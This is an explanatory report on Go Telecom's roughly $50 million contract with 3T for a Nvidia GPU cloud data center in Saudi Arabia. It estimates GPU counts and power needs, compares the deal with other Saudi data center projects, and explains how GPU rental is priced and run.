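# Go Telecom's $50 million contract for an AI cloud data center in Saudi Arabia

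## The contract, the two companies and what an award means

In November 2026 Go Telecom, a Saudi telecommunications operator, awarded 3T a contract worth SAR 185.9 million (about $50 million) to build a cloud data center for artificial intelligence (AI). 3T, a partner of the American computer maker Dell, sells and installs Dell's equipment. The data center will use chips from Nvidia, the American market leader in AI chips. Go plans to rent the computing power to customers in Saudi Arabia.

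The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Engineers first designed them to draw images on screens. Training and running AI models takes huge amounts of the same kind of arithmetic, and GPUs now do most of it. Operators mount several GPUs in each server and stack the servers in racks. Such a rack can draw many times as much electricity as a rack of ordinary office servers, and nearly all of it becomes heat. An AI data center therefore needs power, cooling and network equipment designed for dense racks of GPU servers.

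In a GPU cloud, the provider owns and houses the hardware and rents out its computing power over a network. For instance, a Riyadh bank that wanted to train a model on its own records could send the data to Go's servers, use the GPUs for a few hours or a few months, and pay for the time.

Go pays 3T to deliver a working facility, and customers pay Go once it opens. 3T acts as a systems integrator, a company that buys other makers' equipment and assembles and installs it as one system. 3T has to use Go's payment to buy the servers, presumably from Dell, which buys GPUs from Nvidia. The rest covers 3T's own work and profit. 3T earns its money by finishing the job, so Go carries the risk of having too few customers.

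### Gaps in the terms

Few other details of the deal are confirmed. The exact day of the award, the length of the contract, the payment schedule and the effect Go expects on its accounts are unconfirmed. So are the GPU model, the number of GPUs, the site, the power supply and the opening date. It is also unconfirmed whether any party related to Go has an interest in the deal.

Another Saudi deal shows what a fuller disclosure can contain. Arabian Internet and Communications Services Company, a unit of Saudi Telecom that trades as "solutions", signed a SAR 364 million contract with the data center company Center3. According to Gulf Construction's *Saudi Telecom unit in deal to build data centres across Dammam*, the contract runs for 18 months and is for a named facility, DDC307. The work covers engineering, construction, mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems, testing and handover. The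 list includes no servers, so an investor can tell that the money pays for a building and its technical systems.

Go's contract is worth about half as much, and an equivalent list would clarify much of what it covers. 3T may have to put up a building, fit out a hall that Go already has or leases, or install servers in a finished room. If most of the SAR 185.9 million is spent on concrete, transformers and chillers, it will buy far less computing power than it would if Go already had the space.

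The payment schedule affects which company has to finance the servers before they pass acceptance tests. Buyers of large equipment commonly pay one part in advance, another on delivery and the rest after those tests. If the advance is large, Go has to find the cash months before any customer pays rent. If most of the price falls due after testing, 3T has to finance the servers until then and will probably charge for it.

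### Go Telecom

Go was known for years as Etihad Atheeb Telecommunication Company. By January 2026 the Saudi financial news site Argaam was calling it Etihad GO Telecom. Its shares are listed on the Saudi stock exchange, Tadawul, under the code 7040. Listed companies publish their material contracts there, and Go's announcements since 2024 show the telecom operator taking on more and more information technology (IT) work.

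In October 2024, Go Telecom's orders from Detecon Al Saudia, an IT services company, were still for internet connections. Argaam's *GO wins SAR 127.65M projects* (2024) covers two orders for dedicated circuits, which are lines reserved for a single customer. One was worth SAR 104.88 million over 76 months and the other SAR 22.77 million over 36 months.

The following summer Go won a contract that combined telecoms and IT. The health affairs ministry of the Saudi National Guard chose it to replace the paging system in its hospitals with a unified communications system, for SAR 48.9 million over 36 months, as reported in Argaam's *GO secures SAR 48.9M project with National Guard Health Affairs* (2025). At about the same time, a Go subsidiary, Ejad Tech, won a SAR 12.8 million contract from the national center for plant pests and animal diseases. Argaam's *GO’s subsidiary wins SAR 12.8M project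 from Weqaa Center* (2025) describes the work as 24 months of advisory support for the center's website, business platforms and AI platforms. In January 2026 the Ministry of Health chose Go to develop and deploy an electronic health record system for its medical transport vehicles, for SAR 43 million over 44 months, according to Argaam's *GO Telecom wins SAR 43M contract from Health Ministry* (2026).

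Alongside these projects, Go moved toward cloud computing and AI. At LEAP 2025, a technology conference in Riyadh, it signed a partnership with Nourah Information Technology and a company called OPEX to launch an "educational cloud" and a data center at Princess Nourah University. The partners presented the project as a neutral platform that would give Saudi students and researchers access to digital infrastructure. Go later launched the GO AI Hub at the headquarters of the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology. It describes the hub as a single gateway through which Saudi companies and government bodies can find AI products from local and foreign suppliers. Go also announced agreements with Oracle, the American database and cloud company, and Epic Semi, a semiconductor company, and presented them as a way to strengthen AI infrastructure in the kingdom.

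These announcements show Go's ambitions, but they are weaker evidence that it has run a GPU cloud before. A gateway can connect customers to services that run on other companies' machines, so its owner needs little hardware. The 3T data center would give Go its own GPUs to rent, but Go would also bear their cost when nobody rents them.

Go is the customer in its contract with 3T, whereas it was the supplier in the hospital, health record, advisory and internet circuit projects. Those earlier awards add up to about SAR 232 million in revenue for Go, before its costs and spread over periods of two to more than six years. The 3T contract alone equals four-fifths of that total, which makes it a large purchase for a company whose recent projects have mostly been worth tens of millions of riyals.

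### 3T

The most likely contractor is Total Technical Triangle, a Saudi company that goes by 3T. It was founded in 2005, belongs to the Midis Group of IT companies, and is a Dell partner. This fits the description of Go's supplier, but the identification is based on a matching name and line of business, and only Go or the company itself could confirm it.

If the match is right, Go has chosen the usual kind of firm for this work. Saudi buyers have given other data center projects to IT companies, including solutions and Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS), which is discussed below. Such a company can take responsibility for the whole installation and hire builders and electrical contractors for the parts it does not do itself.

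The label "Dell partner" means the servers probably come from Dell. It does not make Dell responsible for the data center or commit Nvidia to supplying any particular chip by any particular date. It is also unconfirmed whether 3T will operate or maintain the machines after handover, which would affect the price. Go's own customer contracts run for years because they include service as well as equipment. If the 3T contract is similar, part of the SAR 185.9 million pays for support staff and spare parts.

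### The price in dollars and the question of VAT

Saudi Arabia pegs the riyal to the dollar at SAR 3.75, so SAR 185.9 million comes to $49.6 million. Suppliers generally price GPU servers in dollars, so as long as the peg holds, it also protects Go from exchange-rate swings between award and payment.

Value-added tax (VAT) makes more of a difference. The Saudi rate is 15%, and it is unconfirmed whether Go's figure includes it. If it does, the contract is worth SAR 161.7 million before tax (the figure divided by 1.15). If it doesn't, Go's invoices will total SAR 213.8 million including VAT.

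| | If SAR 185.9 million includes VAT | If SAR 185.9 million excludes VAT |
|---|---|---|
| Price before VAT | SAR 161.7 million ($43.1 million) | SAR 185.9 million ($49.6 million) |
| VAT at 15% | SAR 24.2 million ($6.5 million) | SAR 27.9 million ($7.4 million) |
| Total invoiced | SAR 185.9 million ($49.6 million) | SAR 213.8 million ($57.0 million) |

Go's past announcements favor the first reading, that the contract value includes VAT. The values it announced for the internet circuits, the hospital communications system, the advisory work and the health record system all included the tax. This evidence is only suggestive, because Go was the seller in each of those cases and may describe a purchase differently. Until it is known whether this contract's value includes VAT, $43.1 million is the more cautious estimate of what 3T has to spend on the project.

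The tax affects Go's cash flow more than its final cost. A VAT-registered business in Saudi Arabia can normally deduct the VAT it pays on purchases from the VAT it collects from customers. Go would then get the money back, though it might have to pay the tax to 3T well before it receives the refund or deduction.

### From memorandum to signed contract

Saudi companies announce deals at several stages, from a first understanding to a binding contract, and news headlines often describe these stages in similar terms. Whether 3T is already obliged to deliver and Go to pay depends on which stage their data center deal has reached.

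A memorandum of understanding records that two parties intend to work together but usually obliges neither to build or buy anything. MIS signed one with Saudi Fransi Capital, acting for the investment fund Saudi Data Centre Fund 1. O'Grady reports in *MIS may develop data centres in three Saudi cities* that the two sides agreed to study the development of three data centers. The study may not lead to any being built.

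A framework agreement fixes the terms on which one party may later order from the other, and its value depends on those orders. MIS has one with the oil company Saudi Aramco, to lease it data center space with power, cooling and security. The agreement runs for five years, with an option for two more, according to Telecompaper's *MIS wins Aramco contract to lease data centre infrastructure*. Because the value will depend on individual purchase orders, the parties gave no total.

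Go's largest announced project belongs in this category. It began as a non-binding memorandum with Syria's Ministry of Communications and Technology. On July 24, 2025, the two sides signed a five-year framework agreement, whose value Go expected to reach SAR 1.96 billion, or about $523 million, according to Argaam's *GO inks framework pact with Syrian communications ministry* (2025). Go announced the signing at an investment forum in Damascus. The plan includes two data centers, which Go describes as a primary site and a backup, as well as a cybersecurity hub, disaster recovery systems and training for a ministry-appointed team to manage the project.

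The values of the Syrian project and the 3T contract are not directly comparable, although the first is more than ten times the second. The SAR 1.96 billion is a forecast of what Syria may order from Go over five years, and a ministry rebuilding a country's infrastructure after a civil war may order less, or later. The SAR 185.9 million is the price of one job that Go has already decided to give to one supplier, so it may be the firmer commitment.

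An award is the buyer's decision to give a job to a supplier. The parties may still have to agree on the final text, obtain internal approvals and arrange guarantees before they sign. For example, the ministry awarded Go the health record project on January 28, 2026, and Go disclosed the value and duration the next day. It withheld the financial impact until the parties had completed the requirements for signing, Argaam reported. Go did the same with the advisory project in August 2025. In both cases it knew the price but declined to say when the money would appear in its accounts.

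The best-documented example of the whole sequence comes from Humain, an AI company backed by the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. In December 2025 Humain chose MIS to design and build an AI data center. MIS stated only that the project was worth more than 155% of its 2024 revenue. Arab News' *Saudi PIF-backed Humain awards AI data center project to MIS* (2025) calculated a value of nearly SAR 1.88 billion from that revenue of SAR 1.21 billion. MIS then signed the contract, for which Middle East AI News' *MIS signs $500M AI data centre contract with HUMAIN* reports a 12-month term and a positive effect on MIS's results from the second quarter of 2026.

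The interval between an award and the expected signing can last months. *"المعمر" توسع مشاريعها مع "هيوماين" بترسية تشكل 30% من إيراداتها*, published by Al-Eqtisadiah on June 22, 2026, covers a later Humain award to MIS for data center hosting. It puts the value above SAR 381.6 million including VAT and the expected signing date at September 22, three months later.

On the available evidence, Go's deal with 3T has been awarded, but no signing has been confirmed. Calling the deal a "contract" doesn't prove that it was signed, since Arab News also wrote in December that Humain had awarded MIS "a contract" before the signing. If Go and 3T took as long as Humain and MIS allowed for their hosting deal, they would sign around February 2027. That is only an estimate, because two private companies can move much faster or sign on the day of the award.

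If Go follows its past practice, it will report the signing and the expected financial effect in a further statement on Tadawul. The effect will differ from those Go has announced before because Go is the buyer in this contract. A supplier books revenue as it does the work, but Go will first record spending on equipment, then charge that cost against its profits over several years, and earn income only when customers begin to rent.

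## What SAR 185.9 million can buy

The price probably covers a few hundred GPUs. A middle estimate is about 460, with a plausible range of 270 to 790, and the installation would draw 0.7 to 2 megawatts (MW). These figures rest on assumed prices, because the GPU model and the number ordered are unconfirmed. They also depend on how much of the money goes to other equipment and whether Go has to pay for a building.

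### The parts of a GPU installation

Dell's current Nvidia servers show what such an installation contains, though Go may have ordered something different. Dell's PowerEdge XE9780 is an air-cooled server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, each with 270 gigabytes (GB) of memory. An AI model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, have to fit in that memory, which limits the size of the model a GPU can run. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one B300. A trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 GB even at one byte per parameter, so it needs at least four.

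The server that houses the GPUs also has two Intel processors, 4 terabytes (TB) of ordinary memory and 240 TB of storage. The processors run the operating system, prepare data and send work to the GPUs.

When several GPUs share a model, they exchange intermediate results many times a second, and a slow connection leaves them idle. Inside the XE9780, a direct link called NVLink connects the eight GPUs. Dell's *PowerEdge XE9712* extends NVLink across a whole rack, so up to 72 GPUs can exchange data at 1.8 TB per second.

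Traffic between separate servers passes through network adapters, cables and switches. A fast port in a new AI cluster carries 800 gigabits per second each way, or 0.2 TB per second in total, about a ninth of the NVLink speed. Engineers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic inside one server or rack. Dell's newest servers come with Nvidia's BlueField data processing units and Spectrum-X Ethernet switches, according to ITPro's *Dell Technologies unveils massive expansion to Dell AI Factory with Nvidia* (2026). The BlueField units handle networking and security tasks that the host processors would otherwise run.

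A cluster also needs storage that every server can reach. It holds customers' data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training so that the job can resume after a failure. A full checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model can take up about a terabyte, and a long job saves many.

Electricity reaches the servers through transformers, and batteries carry the load during an outage until generators start. Each B300 GPU draws up to 1,100 watts, so the eight in an XE9780 draw up to 8.8 kilowatts (kW). IT Creations' *Dell PowerEdge XE9780 Server* lists twelve power supplies of 3,200 watts each. Their combined 38.4 kW is well above what the server uses because it includes spare capacity in case some supplies fail. Processors, memory, fans and network adapters bring the server's estimated draw to 14 kW. Adding a tenth for switches and shared storage gives about 1.9 kW per GPU.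 Cooling and electrical losses might add another 30% in Riyadh's climate, bringing the total to 2.5 kW per GPU.

The XE9780 has 20 fans that blow its heat into the room, where the building's cooling system removes it. In a liquid-cooled server, coolant flows through plates attached to the chips, which allows much denser racks. Dell aims its air-cooled models at existing company data centers, while some of its liquid-cooled racks hold up to 256 GPUs, according to Digitalisation World's *Dell Technologies unveils next generation enterprise AI solutions with NVIDIA*. Pipes, pumps and heat exchangers for liquid cooling would add to the cost of converting an older hall.

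Finally, the operator needs management software. Dell's *PowerEdge XE series* includes a small separate controller in each server that lets staff monitor and restart the machine remotely. A GPU cloud also needs software to divide the GPUs among customers, keep each customer's data separate and record usage for billing.

### What the building costs

An AI data center in Saudi Arabia costs about $10 million per MW without its computers, judging by recent projects. DataVolt, a Saudi developer, is building a 100 MW facility for around $1 billion in NEOM, a planned development in the country's northwest. It expects to finish within 13 months and sell all the computing power abroad (Martin, 2026, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*). Humain plans a facility of the same capacity, Al-Saad, in Riyadh. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates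 the contract at $1 billion, with an option to expand to 200 MW.

Humain's original contract with MIS, worth nearly SAR 1.88 billion for 50 MW, also works out at $10 million per MW. The two companies have since agreed to raise the capacity to 250 MW. Including VAT, the agreement is worth more than 689% of MIS's 2025 revenue, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *"إم آي إس" توقع عقدا مع "سدايا" بـ 64.6 مليون ريال* (2026). MIS's hosting award from June equaled about 30% of that revenue, which puts the revenue at around SAR 1.27 billion. The expansion would then cost about $2 billion before VAT. That is $8 million per MW if the sum covers all 250 MW, or $10 million if it covers only the added 200 MW.

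These prices almost certainly exclude GPUs. The Al-Saad tender is for engineering, procurement and construction, a common contract for large building projects in which procurement can mean generators, transformers and chillers. DataVolt's chief executive, Rajit Nanda, told Martin that the company expected no trouble "getting the chips we need", which suggests it had yet to obtain them. The likely cost of the servers is stronger evidence. 100 MW can power 40,000 GPUs at 2.5 kW each. Even at $50,000 per GPU, the servers would cost $2 billion, twice the reported price of either facility.

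The rate also matches what investors expect to pay for a building. *AI Data Centers*, a Boston Consulting Group white paper (Werlé, Hamady and colleagues, 2025), reports that investors look for locations and designs that cost less than $10 million per MW for "core and shell works". The term usually means the structure and its main shared systems.

At $10 million per MW, Go's $49.6 million would pay for a facility of about 5 MW, without any computers. Filling it would take around 2,000 GPUs and cost at least another $100 million. Go's project includes Nvidia GPUs and the contract is supposed to deliver a working data center, so 5 MW is a poor estimate of its size.

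The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) sets goals of 3 gigawatts (GW) of AI data center capacity and $130 billion of capital spending by 2030 in *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026). If the money is for that capacity, it comes to about $43 million per MW, more than four times the cost of the building. The comparison is rough because the ministry doesn't state what the $130 billion covers, but servers could explain the gap if the total includes them.

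### A new building or an existing hall

Go's contract more plausibly covers equipment for an existing hall. Saudi companies often write "build" when they mean installing equipment. In December 2024, solutions agreed to "design and build" infrastructure for Center3's data center halls for SAR 150 million. Zawya reported that the work consisted of cabinets, cabling, doors to contain hot air, management software and items such as cameras and cages. Likewise, solutions' SAR 1.39 billion contract with Aramco involves "building advanced computing infrastructure", but Saudi Gulf Projects' *Arabian Internet and Communications Services Company (solutions) Awarded $372.5 million Contract* (2026) describes two supercomputers.

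Go also has its own data center hall, Riyadh 01, on the second floor of a building on Olaya Street. EPI Certification's *Certificate of Conformance* (2025) lists it as Rated-3, which means technicians can service any part of the power and cooling systems while the computers keep running. The hall was first certified in October 2021, and the current certificate runs until October 2027. Go's chief executive, Yahya Al Mansour, said the company was also building infrastructure on its Go Cloud platform to run AI models, according to EnterpriseAM.

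Other telecom operators have started this way. TechAfrica News reported in January 2026 that Ooredoo Kuwait had begun putting Nvidia H200 GPUs into its existing local data center. An operator that already has a data hall can start renting out GPUs sooner than one that has to build. MCIT tells investors to expect 10 to 24 months before a new AI data center opens, and up to 30 months for a full-scale grid connection.

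However, the Olaya Street hall may not suit dense GPU racks. Its rating covers reliability, not how much power each rack can draw. Four XE9780 servers fill most of a standard rack and would need about 56 kW, while many older halls supply 10 kW or less per rack. Go could spread the servers out, but even one would exceed a 10 kW limit. Go would probably have to upgrade the electrical and cooling systems, and the floor would have to bear the new equipment's weight.

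Go could also lease space from another company, an arrangement called colocation. EnterpriseAM reported that solutions had agreed to pay Center3 SAR 261.9 million over five years for data center hosting at several Saudi locations. If Go leased space, more of the money in 3T's contract could go to servers, but Go would have to pay rent separately.

A small new building could still fit within the budget. The rate of $10 million per MW is probably too low for a building that houses only one megawatt of equipment, because a small site has to spread the cost of its grid connection, security and backup systems over fewer servers.

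### Estimating the number of GPUs

The number of GPUs can be estimated with a simple formula:

N = C × s / p

Here N is the number of GPUs, C is the contract value before VAT, s is the share of that value spent on GPU servers, and p is the server cost per GPU, including each GPU's portion of the host server. If C is $49.6 million, s is 70% and p is $50,000, then $34.7 million is spent on servers with about 690 GPUs.

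The server price is the least certain input. Large buyers usually negotiate their own prices, and no 2026 price for the XE9780 is confirmed. The three cases below therefore assume $50,000, $65,000 and $80,000 per GPU, or $400,000, $520,000 and $640,000 per eight-GPU server. The rest of the contract would pay for the network, shared storage, electrical and cooling work, software, support and 3T's profit. The low and middle cases also assume that the announced contract price includes VAT.

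| Case | Contract value before VAT (C) | Share for servers (s) | Server cost per GPU (p) | GPUs (N) | Power for computers | Power with cooling and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $43.1 million | 50% | $80,000 | 269 | 0.5 MW | 0.7 MW |
| Middle | $43.1 million | 70% | $65,000 | 464 | 0.9 MW | 1.2 MW |
| High | $49.6 million | 80% | $50,000 | 794 | 1.5 MW | 2.0 MW |

In the middle case, Go would receive 58 servers. At four per rack, they would need 15 racks, which a modest room could hold if it had enough power and cooling.

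As a rough check on this result, MCIT's goals imply $43 million per MW. At that rate, Go's contract would pay for 1.0 to 1.1 MW, close to the middle case. Werlé and colleagues list another Saudi deal, a $10 billion plan by Humain and the chipmaker AMD for 500 MW, or $20 million per MW. At that rate, Go would get 2.2 to 2.5 MW, somewhat more than in the high case. But the plan dates from 2025, uses another company's chips and may leave out part of the cost.

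A new building would still be feasible, but it would mean fewer GPUs. At 2.5 kW per GPU and $10 million per MW, the building would add about $25,000 per GPU, lowering the middle case from 464 GPUs to about 366. The low case leaves more money for construction, since only half goes to servers.

Import costs could also change how much the money buys. MCIT offers a waiver of customs duty on GPUs for qualifying AI data center investments, but whether Go's project qualifies is unconfirmed.

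The computing power Go gets depends as much on which GPU it chooses as on how many it buys. Nvidia's Rubin GPUs are the generation after the B300. ITPro reports that Dell's new Rubin servers performed 5.5 times as well as the B200, which is slightly older than the B300. If Go ordered Rubin servers at a higher price, it would get fewer GPUs but might get more computing power. Those servers need liquid cooling, which makes them harder to install in an ordinary data hall.

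### What a cluster of this size can do

A few hundred GPUs are enough for most AI work a company or ministry is likely to need. One common job is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a customer's own data. Suppose a bank wants to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Updating every parameter takes around 1.1 TB of GPU memory plus working space, and one XE9780 server has 2.16 TB. If the GPUs reach 40% of their peak speed, a single pass through the data would take less than two hours on that server. Preparing the records and testing the result would probably take much longer.

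The cluster could also run trained models for users (inference). One server could hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter and still have about half its memory free for users' requests. In the middle case, Go could run 58 copies of such a model, or several hundred copies of a smaller one. Many customers could use the cluster at once, although the number depends heavily on the model and the length of their requests.

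Training a new model from scratch takes far more computing. A standard rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of training data, so an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 7 × 10²³ operations. With every GPU working only on that job at 40% of peak speed, training would take about 20 days in the middle case, 12 in the high case and 34 in the low case.

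The budget is too small to buy a cluster that could train the largest models in a reasonable time. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would take the middle-case cluster more than seven years.

Other organizations already use similar equipment. StorageReview reports that one system supports the automated design of circuit boards. Its peak speed is about 0.5 exaFLOPs (half a billion billion operations per second), slightly below Go's low case. According to Nvidia, the telecom operator Fastweb in Italy uses its AI data center to run an Italian language model and sells AI services to schools, banks and manufacturers.

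### Comparison with the largest projects

Go's data center would be small by Saudi standards. MCIT puts the kingdom's total data center capacity at about 470 MW in 2026, up from 70 MW in 2021. The middle case would add about a quarter of one percent to that. In October 2026 Humain expanded its plans with Nvidia by 84 MW, about 70 times as much as the middle case. One unnamed American customer will get 50 MW of that expansion, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

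Some Saudi sites would be far larger. The government's Hexagon data center in Riyadh has a planned capacity of 480 MW and will host more than 290 government systems, OGN reports. Humain and Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, plan to install up to 150,000 AI chips at one site in Riyadh, according to TeleInfoToday. The full 150,000 would be more than 300 times the number of GPUs in Go's middle case, though some of the chips will be Amazon's own rather than Nvidia's.

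The biggest projects announced in 2026 are measured in gigawatts. Nvidia is backing a campus in Ohio with an initial 4.25 GW, where OpenAI will be the tenant (Mitchell, *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike*, 2026). Humain has chosen an infrastructure contractor for a 6 GW campus (MEED, *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure*, 2026). These are planned capacities, and the companies may take years to reach them or never reach them. At those capacities, the Ohio campus would be about 3,500 times the size of Go's middle case, and Humain's about 5,000 times.

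Telenor, the Norwegian telecom operator, is a closer comparison. Nvidia reports that Telenor started with a small GPU cluster for its own use and for outside customers, and is now preparing to expand in a new data center. Go could expand the same way if its first GPUs attract enough customers.

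## How renting GPU computing power works

A GPU cloud rents out a stated number of GPUs for a stated time, and the customer decides what to run on them. Rental is usually priced by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one GPU for one hour, so eight GPUs for three hours come to 24 GPU-hours. When the rental ends, the provider can rent the same GPUs to someone else.

The industry often calls GPU rental "GPU-as-a-service". Hancock (2026), in *Qatar’s Ooredoo, Nvidia, and Nokia unveil multi-billion-dollar AI compute platform*, describes customers as paying only for the period of use, which fits hourly rental. Many customers instead commit to months or years and pay even when their GPUs are idle.

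### What counts as rental

Saudi companies use words like "AI infrastructure" for several arrangements that differ in who owns the GPUs and who pays when they are idle.

| | Who owns the GPUs | Who chooses the model | What the customer pays for | Who bears the cost of idle GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU rental | Provider | Customer | GPU-hours | Depends on the contract |
| Colocation | Customer | Customer | Space, power and cooling | Customer |
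| Private machine | Customer | Customer | The machine and its upkeep | Customer |
| Finished AI model, paid by use | Provider or its supplier | Provider, from a fixed list | Tokens or requests | Provider |

MIS's framework agreement with Aramco is for colocation. It covers Aramco's main data center and its disaster recovery center, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi MIS Signs Five-Year Data Center Services Agreement with Aramco*. The listed services don't include servers, so Aramco has to supply its own. Until Aramco places its first orders, MIS pays for any space it keeps ready.

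Colocation contracts can be very long, partly because moving installed servers is expensive and risky. Microsoft Arabia took space in Saudi data centers for ten years, with two optional five-year extensions, according to Argaam's *MIS inks joint contract for colocation, data center services* (2024).

A company can also lease data center space from one company and provide computing services to others. MIS provides colocation to Humain, Fortune (2026) reports, and Humain rents GPUs to its own customers. Similarly, solutions took hosting space from Center3 to expand its own cloud services, according to Argaam's *solutions signs SAR 261.9M contract with center3* (2025).

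Aramco's SAR 1.39 billion supercomputer project looks like the purchase of a private machine, although it is unconfirmed who will own the hardware or whether it contains GPUs. Aramco (2026) plans to use it to process seismic data and model oil and gas reservoirs, with seven times the computing capacity its exploration and production business has now. solutions by stc (2026) announced the signing of the one-year contract on March 24, 2026, and Aramco expects delivery by early 2027. The contract would therefore end around when the machine starts work, which makes little sense for a rental.

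An older Aramco deal is harder to classify as a rental or a purchase. According to Arab News' *Saudi IT firm solutions by stc seals tech deal with Aramco*, solutions agreed to design, install, host and operate a high-performance computer for SAR 329 million over five years. If solutions kept ownership, Aramco was in effect renting a whole machine. A third deal, from September 2025, is clearly a purchase, because solutions supplies and maintains computing equipment inside Aramco's own data centers, according to Argaam's *solutions signs framework agreement with Saudi Aramco for digital computing infrastructure* (2025).

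Humain and AMD launched "AI in a Box" in August 2026. Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access* (2026) describes a ready-to-use system for companies that are just starting with AI, built on AMD's GPUs and processors and Humain's software. Tbreak reported that the two companies had published no technical specifications and named no customers. It is also unconfirmed whether customers buy or rent the box, and whether it stands in their offices or in Humain's data centers, so it could fall into any of several categories. A bank that buys the box owns a private machine, but it is renting if Humain keeps the box and charges a monthly fee for its GPUs.

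Humain was already renting out computing power on AMD chips in Saudi Arabia by the end of August 2026, as a GPU-as-a-service offering for both training and running models, according to AMD (2026).

### Whole servers, virtual machines, slices and managed models

A provider can rent out its GPUs in larger or smaller units. Smaller units suit more customers, but the provider needs more software to keep those customers apart.

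A customer who rents a whole server, often called "bare metal", chooses the operating system and controls nearly everything that runs on the machine. No other customer's programs run there, but the provider still has to separate customers on the network and in shared storage. It also has to check the server's built-in software between rentals, because a customer with that much control could have tampered with it. Whole servers suit training, which often needs all eight GPUs and the fast links between them.

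A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Software called a hypervisor runs several of them on one server and can assign each one its own GPUs, so four customers could share an eight-GPU server with two GPUs each. The customer controls everything inside the virtual machine, while the provider controls the hypervisor. A serious flaw in the hypervisor could let one customer reach another's data. But the provider can create or remove a virtual machine in minutes, which is faster than wiping and reinstalling a whole server.

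Some jobs need less than one GPU. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a chip into as many as seven slices, each with its own share of the memory and processing units. On a B300, the smallest slice would have roughly 34 GB, enough for a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each. A provider can also let several programs take turns on the whole chip. This is simpler, but one program can slow down or crash another, so it suits colleagues better than competing companies. The customer usually controls only its own program and the software packaged with it. If several customers' programs share the server's operating system, a flaw in that system can expose all of them, so a careful provider puts each customer's slice in a separate virtual machine.

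In managed model serving, the provider runs a model that the customer supplies or picks. The customer's applications send requests over the network, and the provider adds GPUs when traffic rises. The customer controls the model and who may use it, but not the machines. The provider can give each customer a separate copy of the model on separate GPUs, which is safer for confidential work. If customers share a copy, only access keys and the serving software keep their requests apart. Managed serving is still GPU rental when the price depends on GPU time, but customers who pay per token for a model the provider has chosen are buying use of a finished model.

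It is unconfirmed which of these forms Go will offer, though it would probably offer a mix. In the middle case of 464 GPUs, Go could serve at most 58 customers with a whole server each, 464 with one GPU each, or 3,248 with the smallest slice of a GPU each.

### One customer's job from start to finish

Suppose a Riyadh bank wants a model to answer employees' questions about its internal policies and contracts. It starts with an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters so others can download and adapt it. As in the earlier estimate, the model has 70 billion parameters and the bank's documents total 100 million tokens.

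The bank first has to approve Go as a supplier. This may take longer than the computing itself, because Saudi data rules affect what the bank may send. The bank's engineers then reserve one eight-GPU server for three days through a website or a program. Go's system checks the bank's spending limit, finds a free server and issues login keys.

Next, the bank loads its data. Ideally, it first converts the documents to text and removes customers' names on its own computers. The text takes up about a gigabyte or less, so the 140 GB model is the larger transfer. Sending the model would take about 20 minutes over a 1-gigabit-per-second line. Sending 2 TB of scanned pages for Go's servers to convert would take at least four and a half hours over the same line. Encryption protects the files during transfer and in storage.

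A customer who has reserved a whole server can start the job at once. On a shared cluster, the job would join a queue, and a program called a scheduler would decide when and where to run it. The scheduler has to find eight free GPUs in the same server. Two free GPUs on each of four servers wouldn't be suitable, because they would have to exchange results over the slower network. Some GPUs may therefore sit idle even while customers wait.

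During training, the software feeds the documents to the model in small batches. The model predicts each next token, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the errors. Three passes through the documents would take about five hours. If a GPU fails, the bank can restart from the last checkpoint on another server. Go's staff monitor temperatures, power and hardware errors without needing to read the documents. After training, the bank tests the adapted model on questions it kept out of the training data.

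Go's metering software records when the bank received and returned the server. Eight GPUs for 72 hours make 576 GPU-hours, of which training used only about 40. The rest went on setup, failed attempts, testing and nights when nobody was working. Go would normally charge for all 576, because no one else could use the server. The bank could save money by preparing everything in advance and renting for a single day.

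The bill is those GPU-hours times the agreed rate, plus storage and any support. Some cloud companies also charge an egress fee for data that leaves their systems, which makes switching to a competitor more expensive. The bank would pay such a fee to move its 140 GB adapted model to its own computers.

Finally, the bank returns the server and asks Go to delete its data. Go has to clear the GPUs' memory, erase the server's disks and remove the files from shared storage. Ordinary deletion often removes only the record of where a file is, so a provider should overwrite the data or destroy its encryption key. Backups and checkpoints are easy to forget, and five full checkpoints of this model could take up 5 TB. The bank should ask for written confirmation of the deletion. The bank also has to protect the adapted model as carefully as its documents, because a model can sometimes repeat passages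 from its training data.

### Who pays for idle GPUs

Under an on-demand contract, the customer starts and stops renting GPUs when it likes and pays only for the time it has them. The provider usually charges its highest rate for this because it bears the whole risk of GPUs sitting idle. The customer risks finding no GPU free when it needs one. Providers sometimes sell spare capacity at a lower price, on the condition that they can take it back at short notice. If they do, a customer that saves checkpoints regularly loses only the work done since the last one.

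A reserved contract gives the customer a fixed number of GPUs for a period such as a month or a year. The customer pays for every hour of the contract, whether or not the GPUs are used. For example, 64 GPUs for a year come to 560,640 GPU-hours. A customer that used 60% of them would still pay for about 224,000 idle GPU-hours.

Whether to reserve comes down to one comparison. Let *u* be the share of hours in which the customer expects to need the GPUs, *R* the reserved rate and *D* the on-demand rate. Reserving is cheaper when:

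u > R / D

If the reserved rate were 60% of the on-demand rate (an assumed figure), a reservation would save money only for a customer who used the GPUs more than 14.4 hours a day. The bank's three-day job doesn't justify a year's reservation, but an assistant that serves the bank's customers day and night might.

Long-term contracts run for several years and may cover most or all of a data center. Luma, an American AI company, contracted for the full 100 MW of a Humain computing cluster, Humain's chief executive said in Reuters' *AMD, Cisco, and Saudi’s Humain launch AI joint venture*. Such a customer normally has to pay even if it needs less than it expected. Humain would have no unsold capacity at that site, but its income there would depend on a single company's ability to pay.

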